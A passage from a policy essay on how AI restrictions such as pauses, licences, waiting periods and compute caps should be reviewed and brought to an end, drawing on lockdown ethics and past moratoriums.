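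It is less clear who should do the reviewing. In a Capitol Releases news release on the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, recommends "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who answer for real-world results. Competition could make reviews faster, but verifiers who compete for a developer's business may be tempted to go easy on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government assessment could be quicker and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. It adds that any requirement to pass an assessment before release is only as strong as the staff and tools of the government's testing centre.

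Government assessors would suit a licence, where the company has reason to hide information, but not the cryptography pause, where the government would be checking itself. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency capable of dealing with an encryption crisis, so the obvious expert reviewer is the agency that asked for the pause. A better panel would include cryptographers from outside the agency who have security clearances and no stake in the companies.

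Allied governments can provide part of this check. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The confirmation is evidence that the danger was real, but not that researchers needed to stop work.

A reviewer also needs to hear from the people being restricted. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. In 2015 Congress provided for outside lawyers to offer the court another view in important cases. A similar advocate could argue for researchers who have had to stop, and the panel could have the power to shorten the pause.

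The secrecy should also have a review date. People who find a flaw in software often give its maker a fixed period, such as 90 days, to fix it before they publish the details. Replacing cryptography takes longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, and other organisations may need more time. A panel could decide at intervals whether enough organisations had moved for the details to be safe to publish.

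### When a temporary measure stays

The philosophers Rainey and Giubilini (2020) argue in *Return to Status Quo Ante* that a government can't fully justify a lockdown unless it also has a plan to end it. They support strict lockdowns early in a pandemic because people need to be alive and reasonably healthy to enjoy their other freedoms. But a lockdown suspends freedoms to protect a way of life that includes them, so a government that never restored those freedoms would defeat the lockdown's purpose.

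Rainey and Giubilini draw on Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who based the legitimacy of democratic decisions on public discussion. A virus interrupts that discussion, and officials have to act without it. Rainey and Giubilini infer that officials may manage the emergency but may not use it to remake society. If people come to like something introduced during the emergency, such as a universal basic income, they should adopt it later through ordinary politics. During the emergency, a special committee would run the measures. Elected politicians would set it up through normal procedures and keep it separate from the executive, and the courts and other public bodies would scrutinise it.

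This argument applies well to the NSA's request, which officials made quickly and in private. If the government wants lasting rules on who may study cryptography with AI, Congress should debate them openly, even if some of the evidence stays secret. The argument applies less well to a waiting period or licensing requirement that Congress passes in the usual way, because no emergency has interrupted public discussion.

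The idea of returning to normal is also harder to apply to AI. After an epidemic, people can go back to roughly the lives they had before, but ending an AI pause means resuming the development that caused the worry, possibly with better chips and methods. An exit plan for AI therefore has to specify what will be different when work resumes, such as better tests or secure data centres.

Supporters of a restriction will also find it hard to prove that it is still needed. Rainey and Giubilini point out that a successful lockdown can look pointless afterwards because it prevented the deaths that would have shown its value. Similarly, a year without incident under an AI pause could mean either that the pause had worked or that there had never been any danger.

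Some past moratoriums were lifted, while others were extended or led to permanent bans. In 1974 biologists voluntarily suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a conference the next year agreed that most could resume with suitable containment. Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to close all its reactors. The 2012 and 2014 pauses on dangerous flu research both ran well past their planned length. Permanence isn't always a failure, since some indefinite bans, such as those on human cloning, have few opponents. It is a problem when people accepted a restriction because they thought it was temporary.

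An AI pause could last indefinitely without anyone choosing that outcome. If regulators required proof that a model had no hidden aims, and no test could provide it, they would keep extending the pause. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as computation got cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If that continued, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost between $3 million and $10 million in ten years, even without better algorithms. Inspectors would then have many more possible violators to watch, so a cap that was proportionate at first might no longer be after ten years.

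### Choosing how a restriction ends

A law can end a restriction on a fixed date, require officials to renew it regularly, or lift it once a developer meets a safety standard.

| Rule | What ends the restriction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sunset | A date in the law | The danger may still be growing on that date |
| Periodic renewal | A failure to renew | Renewal can become routine |
| Safety standard | A developer passes a test | The test may be too easy, or impossible |

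A fixed end date is the easiest limit on a restriction to understand and the hardest for officials to abuse, but it gives developers little reason to improve safety, since they can wait for it. Ending the restriction when developers meet a safety standard rewards the safety work that a pause is supposed to make possible.

Officials must defend a restriction each time it comes up for renewal, which suits a danger they are still learning about. But renewal limits how long a restriction lasts only if officials sometimes refuse it. A one-year measure renewed nine times out of ten would last ten years on average. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

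#### The waiting period

Amodei's waiting period already has a fixed end for each model, but the agency's power to extend it substantially is a weakness. Before using that power, the agency should have to identify a specific fault, state how much more time evaluators need and let the company appeal. Otherwise a 60-day wait could turn into an indefinite ban on using the model for research. The law itself should also expire after a few years unless Congress renews it, because a rule written for the models of 2027 may not suit those of 2030.

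#### The licence

Regulators should end each model's wait by licensing it once it meets a standard for dangers that tests can detect. They could publish the kinds of test and the pass mark but keep the exact questions secret, so that developers couldn't train a model merely to pass.

The regulator's decisions also need a deadline, because a developer that never gets an answer is in the same position as one under a ban. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer could release a model that stays on its own servers. A model with downloadable weights should wait for a decision from a higher authority, because nobody can recall the weights after release.

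Powers to block a model need similar limits. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes the bill's power to suspend a model's development or deployment. A suspension order should state the fault the developer must fix and set a date for another review.

#### The compute cap

A compute cap is the hardest of the three to end well. A fixed end date would risk the sudden leap that Bostrom warns about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets a standard of no risk of catastrophe, which may be impossible to meet.

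Combining renewal with a gradually rising cap would avoid both problems. Suppose the cap began at 10²⁵ operations and doubled every year unless the member countries voted to hold it. The cap would take ten years to reach about 10²⁸, so developers could not make a sudden leap. Countries that wanted to hold it would have to give reasons each time, which keeps the burden of proof on those who favour the restriction.

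The drawback of this rule is that the ceiling would rise whenever the United States and China failed to agree, which happens often. People who think the danger is large would want the opposite default, with the ceiling fixed until both countries voted to raise it. Either country could then keep the cap in place indefinitely. A compromise would hold the ceiling for the first three years, then let it rise unless members voted otherwise. That would give supporters of the cap three years to develop better tests and produce evidence for keeping it.
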